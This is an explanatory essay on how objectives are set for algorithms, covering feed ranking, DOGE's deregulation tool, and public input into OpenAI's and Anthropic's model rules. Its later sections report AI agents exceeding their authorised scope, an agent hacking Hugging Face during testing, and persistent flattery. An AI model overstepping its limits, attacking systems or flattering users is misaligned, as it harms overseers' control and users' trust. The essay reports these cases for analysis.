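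The study followed 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. After three ordinary days, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts down for some people and adding more for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. People then rated their feelings about the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to three or more years of the long-term trend in how Americans feel about the other party. However, the 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

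*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* reported the X experiment in *Science* in November 2025. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) notes that its conclusions contradict the earlier research, which Meta funded. The results may conflict less than this suggests, because switching to a chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds political and unreliable ones, and these effects could cancel out. The X experiment changed only the ranking of hostile posts.

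The study also found no significant effect on engagement, which the researchers take as a sign that platforms could make the change without much loss. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who saw extra hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, against 0.52% in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but a company that depends on engagement would want a larger trial before concluding that it was.

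### What one person's feed cannot show

Each of these studies looked at individual users for three months at most, and none could measure how ranking changes what people post. Suppose the ranking formula leads a party to raise its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%, as the Polish team claimed. A researcher then gives half the party's followers a chronological feed. Both halves still see a party whose posts are 80% negative, so the experiment finds no difference between them, even though the formula caused the increase.

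Detecting how publishers and parties respond to a ranking formula would require changing it for a whole country and waiting for them to notice. Facebook was well placed to try this because it already used different formulas in different countries, but outside researchers with a browser extension cannot do it. The 2020 study found no effect, which is therefore decent evidence that switching one person's feed for three months does little to their politics, but weak evidence about what MSI did to politics in Poland.

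### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some power over these formulas. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in plain language, in their terms and conditions, the main parameters of their recommender systems (the systems that choose and order content), including which criteria matter most and why. Articles 34, 35 and 38 apply only to very large services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 38 requires these services to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user. Under Article 34, they must assess at least once a year whether their services, including their recommender systems, create serious risks, such as risks to elections, fundamental rights and public health. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against those risks,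 which can include changing the recommender system. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

Disclosing a ranking system's main parameters, or even all of its weights, does not let anyone else choose its objective. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, explains that the system picks about 500 posts, predicts how the user will respond and ranks them by a "relevance score". It lists many of the predictions and the data behind them. Meta says elsewhere that there are over 100 prediction models and groups the main ones by how often they matter. Neither page gives any weights. A reader can learn that comments count, but not whether a comment is worth 2 likes or 30, which decides whether the photo or the article comes first. Meta has a fair reason for some secrecy, because spammers would use the weights.

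Article 38 lets users leave the company's ranking formula, usually for a chronological feed, but does not let them write a different one. Facebook and Instagram had chronological feeds, but they were hard to find, and the apps kept returning users to the profiled version. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the option easy for Dutch users to reach and to keep it on once they had chosen it, with penalties of €100,000 a day up to €5 million.

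Articles 34 and 35 come closest to regulating the objective itself. Had they applied in 2018, Facebook would have had to assess the effect of MSI on elections, and its researchers' report on the Polish and Spanish parties is the kind of evidence such an assessment needs. But the company would have written the assessment itself, and its managers had already seen much of this evidence and been slow to act on it. The law adds a regulator that can demand the documents and reject the company's remedy.

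The Commission has been slow to use that power on ranking. Its first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. In January 2026 it widened its investigation of X's recommender system. In February it provisionally found that TikTok features such as endless scrolling, automatic play and highly personalised recommendations were addictive, and that the company had not done enough about the risk. It suggested that TikTok would need to change the basic design of its service, including the recommender system. TikTok had the right to reply before any decision. Even if the Commission confirms the finding, TikTok would choose the new formula and the Commission would judge whether it was good enough.

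## Choosing United States regulations to repeal

The US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit first led by Elon Musk, built and used an AI tool that reads federal rules and recommends which to delete. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on a DOGE presentation that proposed removing about 100,000 of some 200,000 rules by January 2026, the first anniversary of President Trump's return to office.

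Trump had set the objective himself. On 31 January 2025 he ordered agencies to repeal ten regulations for every new one. In February he told them to review all their rules for consistency with his policies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's DOGE to Lead White House Purge of Federal Regulations* (2025). *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*, an account by the legal group Democracy Forward of its requests for government records, shows that staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had lists of proposed deletions by late May or early June. Setting the objective and turning it into lists therefore took about four months, and nobody outside the executive branch had to agree.

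### How the tool works

HUD later had to release some of DOGE's slides and instructions. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) shows that the tool checks one section of a regulation at a time against the statutes behind it and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a statute requires the section. If the answer is yes, it looks for individual clauses to cut. DOGE's prompt was more than 8,000 words long and included nine criteria. Some are legal, such as whether the rule has a clear basis in the best reading of the statute. Others concern policy, such as whether the rule's costs "appear to outweigh public benefits" or whether it holds back innovation.

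"Not required" is a much weaker finding than "not allowed". Congress often sets an aim and leaves the details to an agency. A law telling an agency to keep rented homes safe might permit a rule on smoke alarms without requiring one. The tool could correctly classify that rule as not required, even though it would be lawful and might save many lives.

The slides list only legal texts as inputs, so the model apparently had to judge costs and benefits without any data on either. (HUD has withheld parts of the prompt, which may have contained more.)

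Staff then mark each finding "agree", "disagree" or "exclude", and lawyers check the results. The tool drafts the repeal documents, and lawyers edit them and send them to the White House office that reviews regulations. After the public comments, the tool groups the comments by argument, staff choose which arguments to include, and the tool drafts a final rule within minutes.

The instructions for agency staff make deletion the default, although DOGE promises in its slides that these staff "make all the decisions". An official who wants to keep a section that the tool would delete should write three or four sentences explaining why. Deleting a section that the tool would keep takes about one sentence, and accepting a proposed deletion takes none. Saving 500 sections would therefore take at least 1,500 sentences.

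### A classifier with a target

The tool is a classifier, not strictly an optimiser, because it sorts sections one by one and never compares one set of repeals with another. It can therefore miss connections between sections. In an example from the instructions, deleting one section removes the definition of a director's role that another section relies on, and staff have to repair the second section by hand.

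A numerical target can still distort a classifier. If only 60,000 of the 200,000 rules failed the test, an administration that insisted on 100,000 deletions would have to delete at least 40,000 rules that passed, or make the test harder to pass. HUD withheld the contents of some slides, including one titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance".

The 100,000 figure may not have been a target. The Independent describes it as a goal, whereas Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations* presents it as the number of regulations the AI had found unnecessary. But DOGE claimed to have reviewed only about a thousand sections at HUD by then, along with some rules at one other agency, so the figure is very unlikely to have been a finding about all 200,000.

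The project is still a good test of delegation. The president supplied a broad aim, and DOGE's staff turned it into criteria that a model could apply. WIRED's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming* identifies the main developer as Christopher Sweet, until recently a third-year university student, and says the tool mainly used Google's Gemini models. As with the housing tool in Santa Clara County, whoever turned the aim into criteria also made policy choices. The order to review regulations did not specify how strong the evidence against a rule had to be to justify a "delete" answer.

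### What DOGE did and what it claimed

Three HUD employees told the *Post* that AI had recently reviewed hundreds of rules or more, according to WJBC. In its own presentation, DOGE claimed that the tool had completed decisions on 1,083 sections at HUD in under two weeks and had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Silver, a former CFPB rule writer, quotes these claims in *AI for Federal Rulemaking*.

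The Express Tribune's *DOGE deploys AI to target thousands of federal regulations* notes that the White House had not formally endorsed all of the plan to extend the tool to every agency. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* reports that HUD's inventory of AI uses does not list the tool, and that a person familiar with the released records could not tell whether HUD had repealed any rule because of it.

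DOGE's claim about speed is doubtful too. In its presentation, DOGE estimates that repealing a section takes 36 hours of staff time without AI and 2.4 hours with it. The 36 hours include 10 for lawyers to analyse and answer more than 100,000 public comments, which is about a third of a second per comment. Even if a rule had 20 sections and lawyers spent 10 hours on each, they would have about seven seconds per comment. Silver recalls that seven lawyers and economists worked nearly full-time for over a year on a single CFPB rule. He accepts that a much smaller team could write a repeal, but not in 36 hours.

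The administration has completed many repeals, though far fewer than 100,000. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* counts 752 deregulatory actions completed between October 2025 and early July 2026, with another 702 planned. These figures are not directly comparable with DOGE's, because one action can remove many sections. They also do not show how many repeals involved AI.

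### What the count leaves out

The table shows three invented rules, with yearly amounts in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Cost to firms | Benefit to others | Net gain from repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A form for a defunct programme | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A duplicate inspection | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| A smoke alarm requirement | 40 | 200 | −160 |

Repealing all three removes more rules than repealing only the first two, and saves firms 91 million instead of 51 million. But it leaves the public 119 million worse off overall, while repealing only the first two leaves it 41 million better off.

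A count also gives a trivial repeal the same weight as a huge one. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reports that the administration projects savings of $1.5 trillion from its current programme, up from $211.8 billion the year before. Most of this comes from a single repeal, that of the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare. Trump puts the cost of the policies based on that finding at $1.3 trillion. Liberal groups object that the projected savings do not fully account for the benefits of environmental, safety and consumer rules.

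Sometimes a repeal does not reduce the burden on firms. A CFPB rule that Silver helped to write bans lenders from tying loan officers' pay to interest rates and other loan terms. Repealing it would count as one rule removed, but the underlying statute would then apply directly, and Silver considers the statute far more onerous.

People also make plans around rules, as families in Boston did around school start times. A lender may have designed its contracts to fit a regulation, and a tenant may have chosen a home because of the protection a regulation gave. The losses from a repeal may fall on people with little influence over the decision. HUD's regulations, for example, cover sex discrimination in mortgage assistance and legal aid for people facing foreclosure.

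### The case for using it

Defenders can fairly reply that voters elected a president who had promised to cut regulation. Officials who would rather keep the rules have no mandate to ignore him. Agencies also seldom review their old rules, partly because of the work involved. The Committee to Unleash Prosperity's *AI Tool Will Help DOGE Eat Federal Regulations* estimates that reviewing 100,000 rules would take 3.6 million hours under the current system. This total is DOGE's figure of 36 hours per rule multiplied by 100,000, but the true total is probably higher, which strengthens the case for automation.

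A machine-generated list of rules for defunct programmes would be useful under any president. Silver doubts most of DOGE's numbers but thinks AI could do much of the work of sorting public comments. He worked on a payday lending rule that drew more than 1.4 million comments.

The argument from the election is weaker for particular rules. No one voted on the wording of the nine criteria. Voters also elected the Congresses that passed the statutes, and a president's promise to cut regulation does not change those statutes.

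### What the law requires

To repeal a rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must usually publish a proposal, consider public comments and publish a final rule, as it did when it made the rule. It must also explain why it has changed its mind. According to the legal blog Notice & Comment, the final rule must respond to all significant comments. Staff who picked only the arguments they liked from the tool's groupings would risk breaking that requirement.

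There are exceptions. DOGE's instructions let staff recommend a quicker procedure for repeals they expect to be uncontroversial. The White House has also told agencies to use a "good cause" exception to skip public comment when a rule is plainly unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions, but people would often want to comment on whether the rule is plainly unlawful. The transplant board also skipped comment before its emergency vote.

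Courts can overturn a repeal that conflicts with a statute or lacks a reasoned explanation. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves whether an agency has acted within its authority, and may not defer to the agency merely because a law is ambiguous. DOGE cites this decision as a basis for its criteria, but the decision also applies to repeals. If an agency repeals a rule only because a model classified it as not allowed by law, a judge who reads the law differently can restore the rule. In 2020 the Supreme Court rejected the first Trump administration's attempt to end a programme protecting some young immigrants from deportation, partly because officials had not considered how people relied on the programme.

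### May an agency delegate to an algorithm?

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, argue that existing law leaves room for agencies to use machine learning, even to make rules. Congress may delegate power to an agency if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. The algorithms they discuss need a mathematical objective, which is more precise than most statutes. If officials choose that objective and remain responsible for the result, the algorithm is more like a measuring instrument than an official with discretion.

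One of their conditions is that people should still be able to deal with a sympathetic human official. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, goes further and suggests that responsible use of algorithms might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than current practice. This is plausible for some tasks, since human officials are also biased and inconsistent.

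However, DOGE's tool fits the argument poorly. Its nine criteria have no weights, and phrases such as "undue burdens" leave much to the model's interpretation. Officials chose the prompt's wording, but it does not fix the trade-offs as a formula would, so two models given the same prompt could delete different rules.

It is also hard to find out what the model relied on. Courts can reject an agency's decision if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend the agency to consider. Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* points out that an agency using a commercial model may not know whether such factors influenced the model's answer, and that the usual rules for buying commercial software give the government little power to demand details of how the company trained the model. An official could avoid much of this problem by checking the statute and writing an independent justification, but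 that would take some of the time the tool is meant to save.

### Errors and a court ruling

The first public sign of error appeared in the *Post*'s original report. According to Avaz's *Trampova administracija koristi alat umjetne inteligencije kako bi smanjila polovinu saveznih propisa*, a Bosnian account of that report, a HUD official had found several cases in which the tool misread the law. Nobody has published an error rate. More than a year later, there is also no public record of a change to the criteria, so the time taken to revise them cannot be measured.

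No court appears to have ruled on a regulation repealed with the tool. The closest case concerns grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. In 2025 two DOGE staff members gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of these grants and asked about each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum's grant because the museum wanted to create an "inclusive" experience, and a documentary about a massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. DOGE used the answers to help cancel more than 1,400 grants.

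In May 2026 a federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional. The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had only provided context. The judge replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results, so the classifications were "the Government's own". The ruling is consistent with Coglianese and Lehr's view that officials remain responsible for what they ask an algorithm to do.

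The judge could see the prompt, but HUD's prompts are mostly hidden from outsiders. Harper, who writes about government secrecy for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, reports that the department has withheld over 100 documents about its use of AI on regulations, claiming that prompts are part of its confidential deliberations. If courts accept that claim, people challenging a repeal may find it much harder to show what objective the model was given.

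### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become minister for public procurement and make government tenders free of corruption. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant on the government's website, helping people obtain official documents. The decree behind the appointment made Rama responsible for setting up Diella, so the title gave it no independent legal authority. There is no clear public evidence that it has decided a tender. DOGE's tool probably had more influence, even without a title, because its proposed deletions stood unless an official objected in writing.

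## Public input into the rules of AI models

The US housing department withheld parts of the prompt behind DOGE's tool, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic publish the rules they want their AI models to follow. Both companies have also asked members of the public what those rules should say. The people they asked agreed on more than readers might expect. But they could not make either company adopt a rule, and a model might not follow the rules its developer adopts.

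### How a written rule reaches a model

The clinic authority could write down the formula it wanted an optimiser to maximise, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer from ChatGPT or Claude. Companies train a model to score answers instead. They start with a language model that has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of its answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answers higher. Companies then train the language model further to produce higher-scoring answers. The reward model is the objective function, and it is a proxy for what the raters want.

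The usual method of scoring answers assumes that an answer with score a beats one with score b with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's score is about 0.4 higher than B's. A model trained only to maximise the score would give everybody A, including the 40% who prefer B.

With more than two answers, using this method also means using a voting rule, whether or not the company intended to. If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted scores give the same ranking as the Borda rule from the Pittsburgh food project. An answer can therefore score highest even if most raters prefer a different one.

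Written rules can replace some of the human comparisons. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, the company writes a list of principles called a constitution. The language model produces two answers to a prompt, and a model picks one according to a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." The company then trains the reward model on many such choices. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written list much more easily than the judgements of paid raters.

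Although a constitution of this kind assigns no weights to its principles, repeating a principle gives it more influence, because training draws one at random for each comparison. Suppose three principles favour a frank answer to a medical question and one favours a cautious answer. The frank answer wins 75% of the comparisons and scores about 1.1 points higher. If someone adds two rewordings of the cautious principle, each answer has three principles in its favour, and they tie.

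OpenAI's rules for its models are in a document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the document is mainly for people to read, and that the company teaches different behaviours with different techniques. One of these, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason about the written policy before it answers.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

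In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested whether the public could write a constitution for an AI model (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not allow matching by race. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data.

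Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. (That is 38 votes each, although the paper gives an average of 34.)

The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything. Today's AI agents can send emails, so that statement would now be relevant.

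The researchers chose among the remaining statements using a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one of 708 people and one of 386. The groups total 1,094 people, 92 more than the study recruited. A statement's score is the share of the first group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the second group that does.

Suppose 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group agree with a statement. About 88% of all participants agree, but the statement scores 0.69. Another statement has 86% support in both groups and scores 0.74. The cutoff was 0.723, so only the second statement would be included, even though slightly fewer participants agree with it.

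*Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The score protects a minority that Polis recognises as a group, but does little for a minority spread across both groups. If 5% of each group rejects a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement scores 0.90 and passes easily.

The researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. They wanted two documents of similar length so that the same training method would work on both. The agreement cutoff of 0.723 resulted from that count, not from a judgment about how much agreement was enough. If Anthropic's constitution had contained fewer ideas, the cutoff for the public's statements would have been higher.

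The researchers merged similar statements so that repetition would not give any idea extra weight. Anthropic's own constitution had no such safeguard, and it contains the word "harmless" six times. Finally, they reworded each statement as an instruction. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Huang and colleagues acknowledge that each of these steps involved judgement.

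About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused more on discouraging bad behaviour.

### Two models, two constitutions

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. Both models got about 72% on a test of general knowledge and language and about 85% on school mathematics. People who talked to both noticed little difference. The largest gap in their ratings was 22 points on the Elo scale, best known from chess, which means that they would prefer one model about 53% of the time. (The paper calls this measure "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is hard to tell which model did better.)

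The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. It was also more likely to answer factual questions that some people find controversial. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

Yet the model with the public's rules gave answers that resembled Americans' political opinions less, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it declined to give an opinion more often. That seems consistent with what participants wanted, since people can want a model to be impartial without wanting it to share their views. Comparing a model's opinions with the public's is therefore a poor way to check whether the model follows the public's rules.

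The experiment had only one model for each constitution, so chance could account for some of the differences. It also did not measure how well each model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated this, then tested it and found that models trained with Constitutional AI did well on principles about what to avoid but struggled with principles about what to do. If that holds generally, it may be harder to train a model to follow the public's constitution.

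Anthropic trained the model for research and did not replace Claude's constitution with the public's. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, when training its Claude 3 models.

### What OpenAI asked and what it changed

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024) presented a first draft of its rules so that people could discuss the practical choices in shaping a model's behaviour. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

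OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a fuller exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. Each person looked at 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave reasons. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

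People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement rate is weaker support for the Spec than it sounds. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, guessing would have produced 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that its ranking model was trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The model might therefore have agreed with people nearly as often without the Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the model rank the answers again without it.

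OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In the first, a reasoning model drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against the reasons people had given. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that people would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this. However, the second method could not be used with a million people, because a researcher could not read all their reasons. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals from either method.

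The company's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) both list the main outcomes.

| Subject | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clarified that the Spec allows it, whatever the topic, politician or party |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Rejected wider permission, despite support from many participants |
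| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed, despite support from a large share of participants |

OpenAI rejected tailored political content because someone could use it to target individuals on a large scale. This is a good reason, and participants who judged one answer at a time were unlikely to think of it. Boston's families had the opposite problem because they discussed general goals without seeing what these would mean for particular schools. Still, the only OpenAI change whose wording is known makes explicit a limit that many participants wanted to relax.

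OpenAI also says public input is less likely to change rules that are higher in the Spec's hierarchy. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the levels since September 2025 have been root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody in a conversation can override a root rule, but a user can override a user-level rule by asking. The public therefore has most influence over defaults that people could already change. Those defaults still matter because many users will never change them.

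The revised Spec came out on 12 September 2025, 16 days after OpenAI published the survey results. OpenAI's account does not include a start date for the survey, so the total time taken to set the rules is unknown.

### Consultation and control

Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec. Dozens have written parts of it, and staff from many departments approve the final text. The company revised it at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026.

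The latest revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, on 29 October, reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that it also moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can explicitly override it. This change may matter little in practice, but OpenAI did not need anyone outside the company to agree to it. Infobae reports in *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) that OpenAI invited comments on the new values and the trade-offs between them.

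Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Company staff led by the philosopher Amanda Askell wrote it, with comments from outside experts and Claude models. As thezvi points out, the constitution emphasises character and virtue, whereas the Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action. Anthropic expects to keep revising the constitution and does not appear to have given anyone outside the company a vote on changes.

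The Democracy Levels framework, by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, helps to compare these arrangements. Its levels run from minimal consultation to substantive collective control, according to the summary in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026). Asking who decides at each stage roughly indicates where each arrangement belongs.

| | Who proposed rules or options | Who chose | Where the rules applied |
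|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 experiment | Mostly the public | The public's votes, after researchers' editing | A research model |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's products |
| Model Spec, October 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's products |
| Anthropic's 2026 constitution | Anthropic | Anthropic | Claude |

The public had a good deal of control over the text in 2023, but hardly anyone used the resulting model. OpenAI's survey concerned products that people do use, but it was only a consultation. Neither company promised in advance to accept the result.

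A binding public vote is possible, but Facebook's attempt went badly. In 2009 the company promised to follow the result of a vote on its policies if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, far short of the roughly 300 million required. Most of them opposed the company's proposals, which included ending such votes, but Facebook ended the votes anyway.

Bachmann and colleagues think that collective control should cover much more than a written document. A public body could also help decide whether to build a system at all, what data to use, who labels it, and what the training rewards. They suggest that a deliberative council, advised by experts, might decide how much each group's preferences count. This would be far more demanding than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has offered.

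### Should companies write the rules?

The best argument for letting companies write the rules is speed. OpenAI tries to keep the Model Spec no more than three months ahead of what its models do. It retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, about six months after launch. A citizens' assembly that took a year to write rules for a model might finish after the company had withdrawn the model.

But this argument applies mainly to detailed rules. A principle such as staying within the limits a user has set can last through many models, so the public could decide such principles slowly while companies filled in the details. OpenAI compares its own approach to a written constitution interpreted through case law, but in most countries the people who decide the cases do not also write the constitution.

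Companies can also produce a more coherent document. Suppose three people vote on these statements.

| | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should answer every lawful question | Yes | Yes | No |
| Questions about picking locks are lawful | Yes | No | Yes |
| The AI should refuse questions about picking locks | No | Yes | Yes |

Each person's views are consistent, but each statement wins by two votes to one, and the three statements contradict one another. The 2023 experiment had some protection against this because every statement it adopted had the support of at least 72% of each group. If nobody accepts all three statements in a set like this, their average support cannot exceed two-thirds.

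But such a high threshold favours statements too general to dispute, such as that an AI should be respectful. General principles conflict in particular cases, and Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve those conflicts. OpenAI writes that the Spec should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them", and a company can do this more easily than people voting on separate statements can. An assembly that drafted and debated a whole document might also do this.

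The argument from expertise is more mixed. OpenAI's staff know more than survey participants about how people misuse models and what training can achieve. But OpenAI argues that intelligence alone cannot settle trade-offs between values, and if this is true of a very capable model, it is also true of the people who build one.

Companies also have interests of their own. One of the three main goals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. This often gives OpenAI a reason to protect users as well, but a public body would be unlikely to choose it as a main goal. The Spec also commits OpenAI to optimising answers for users' benefit and not for revenue. This is a good rule, but outsiders have few ways to check whether the company follows it.

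Giving the public authority over the rules of AI models requires deciding who the public is, a difficulty that better surveys would not remove. The 2023 experiment asked only Americans. About a third of the people in OpenAI's survey lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. OpenAI could instead sample its users, but a model that writes political messages also affects voters who have never used it. Giving every country one vote would give Iceland as much influence as India, which has far more people.

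OpenAI suggests that future work could define several sets of defaults for people with different values. This would help with tone and perhaps with erotica, but not with rules about harm to third parties, because stricter settings on a person's own account don't protect them from a manipulative message generated on someone else's.

### A rule that a model did not follow

Since September 2025, the Model Spec has required AI agents to act only within a scope agreed with the user. A year later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

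Hardly anyone would object to this rule, so wider consultation would not have prevented the failure. OpenAI had explained in March 2026 why its models do not fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind the text, or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. No training process covers every situation. A model that behaved well in training can also behave differently elsewhere because of goal misgeneralisation.

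Reliability is harder to maintain over long tasks. If an agent stays within its limits on 99.9% of its actions, and each action is independent, it has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 actions without a breach. At 99.99%, the chance is about 90%. A model that rarely breaks a rule in conversation could therefore break it often when it works alone for hours.

The same gap appears with flattery, a less dangerous behaviour. The Model Spec already discouraged it in March 2026, but Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* shows that OpenAI was still updating GPT-6 in October to make its answers less flattering. If raters or users tend to prefer flattering answers, the training signal will work against the written rule.

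OpenAI has published Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as much of its Model Spec as possible. Newer models complied more often in these tests, though OpenAI notes that judging older models by newer rules slightly exaggerates the improvement. The tests are open to outside checking, but they use few examples and are unlikely to catch a fault that appears only after hundreds of actions.

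OpenAI found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra in its own tests before release, and the public learned of it from a newspaper. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that the October revision also followed OpenAI's disclosure that an autonomous agent had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

The revision gives more detailed guidance on scope. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which a model books a business trip to London with a limit of $4,000 and 24 hours, and must never exceed those limits, even if doing so would benefit the user. OpenAI published this guidance about a month after the Reuters report, but says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. The time needed to correct the behaviour therefore cannot be measured yet.

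## Whether institutions can keep pace

OpenAI revised its Model Spec at least five times in little more than a year, and it needed nobody else's agreement to do so. Public bodies usually do need agreement, and several writers fear that they will fall behind as AI improves. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI is quickly making larger planning tasks feasible.
2. Institutions take years to agree on objectives.
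3. AI will speed up agreement much less than it speeds up technology.
4. Companies, or whoever else holds power, will fill the gap with defaults of their own.
5. Those defaults will be hard to reverse.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can do research to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. People would not speed up to match, so the effect would be like living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, thought that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a far riskier decision.

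*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) says that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) also describes parliaments and regulators struggling to keep up, and adds that there is no established science for deciding what goal function to optimise. Most of the argument that others will fill the gap left by slow institutions, and that people will find it hard to take back control, comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025).

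### Feasible and deployed

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. The trend is clearly upward, although most of the tasks involve software, and a planning system that failed half the time would be no use to a transplant network.

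Most of the earlier cases were limited by a shortage of skilled work, such as cleaning data and writing the formula, rather than by computing. Boston needed a team from MIT to do this work. If AI agents can do days of it, every school district and hospital group could have an optimiser, and each would need an objective. The number of objectives to set would then put more pressure on institutions than the speed of any one calculation.

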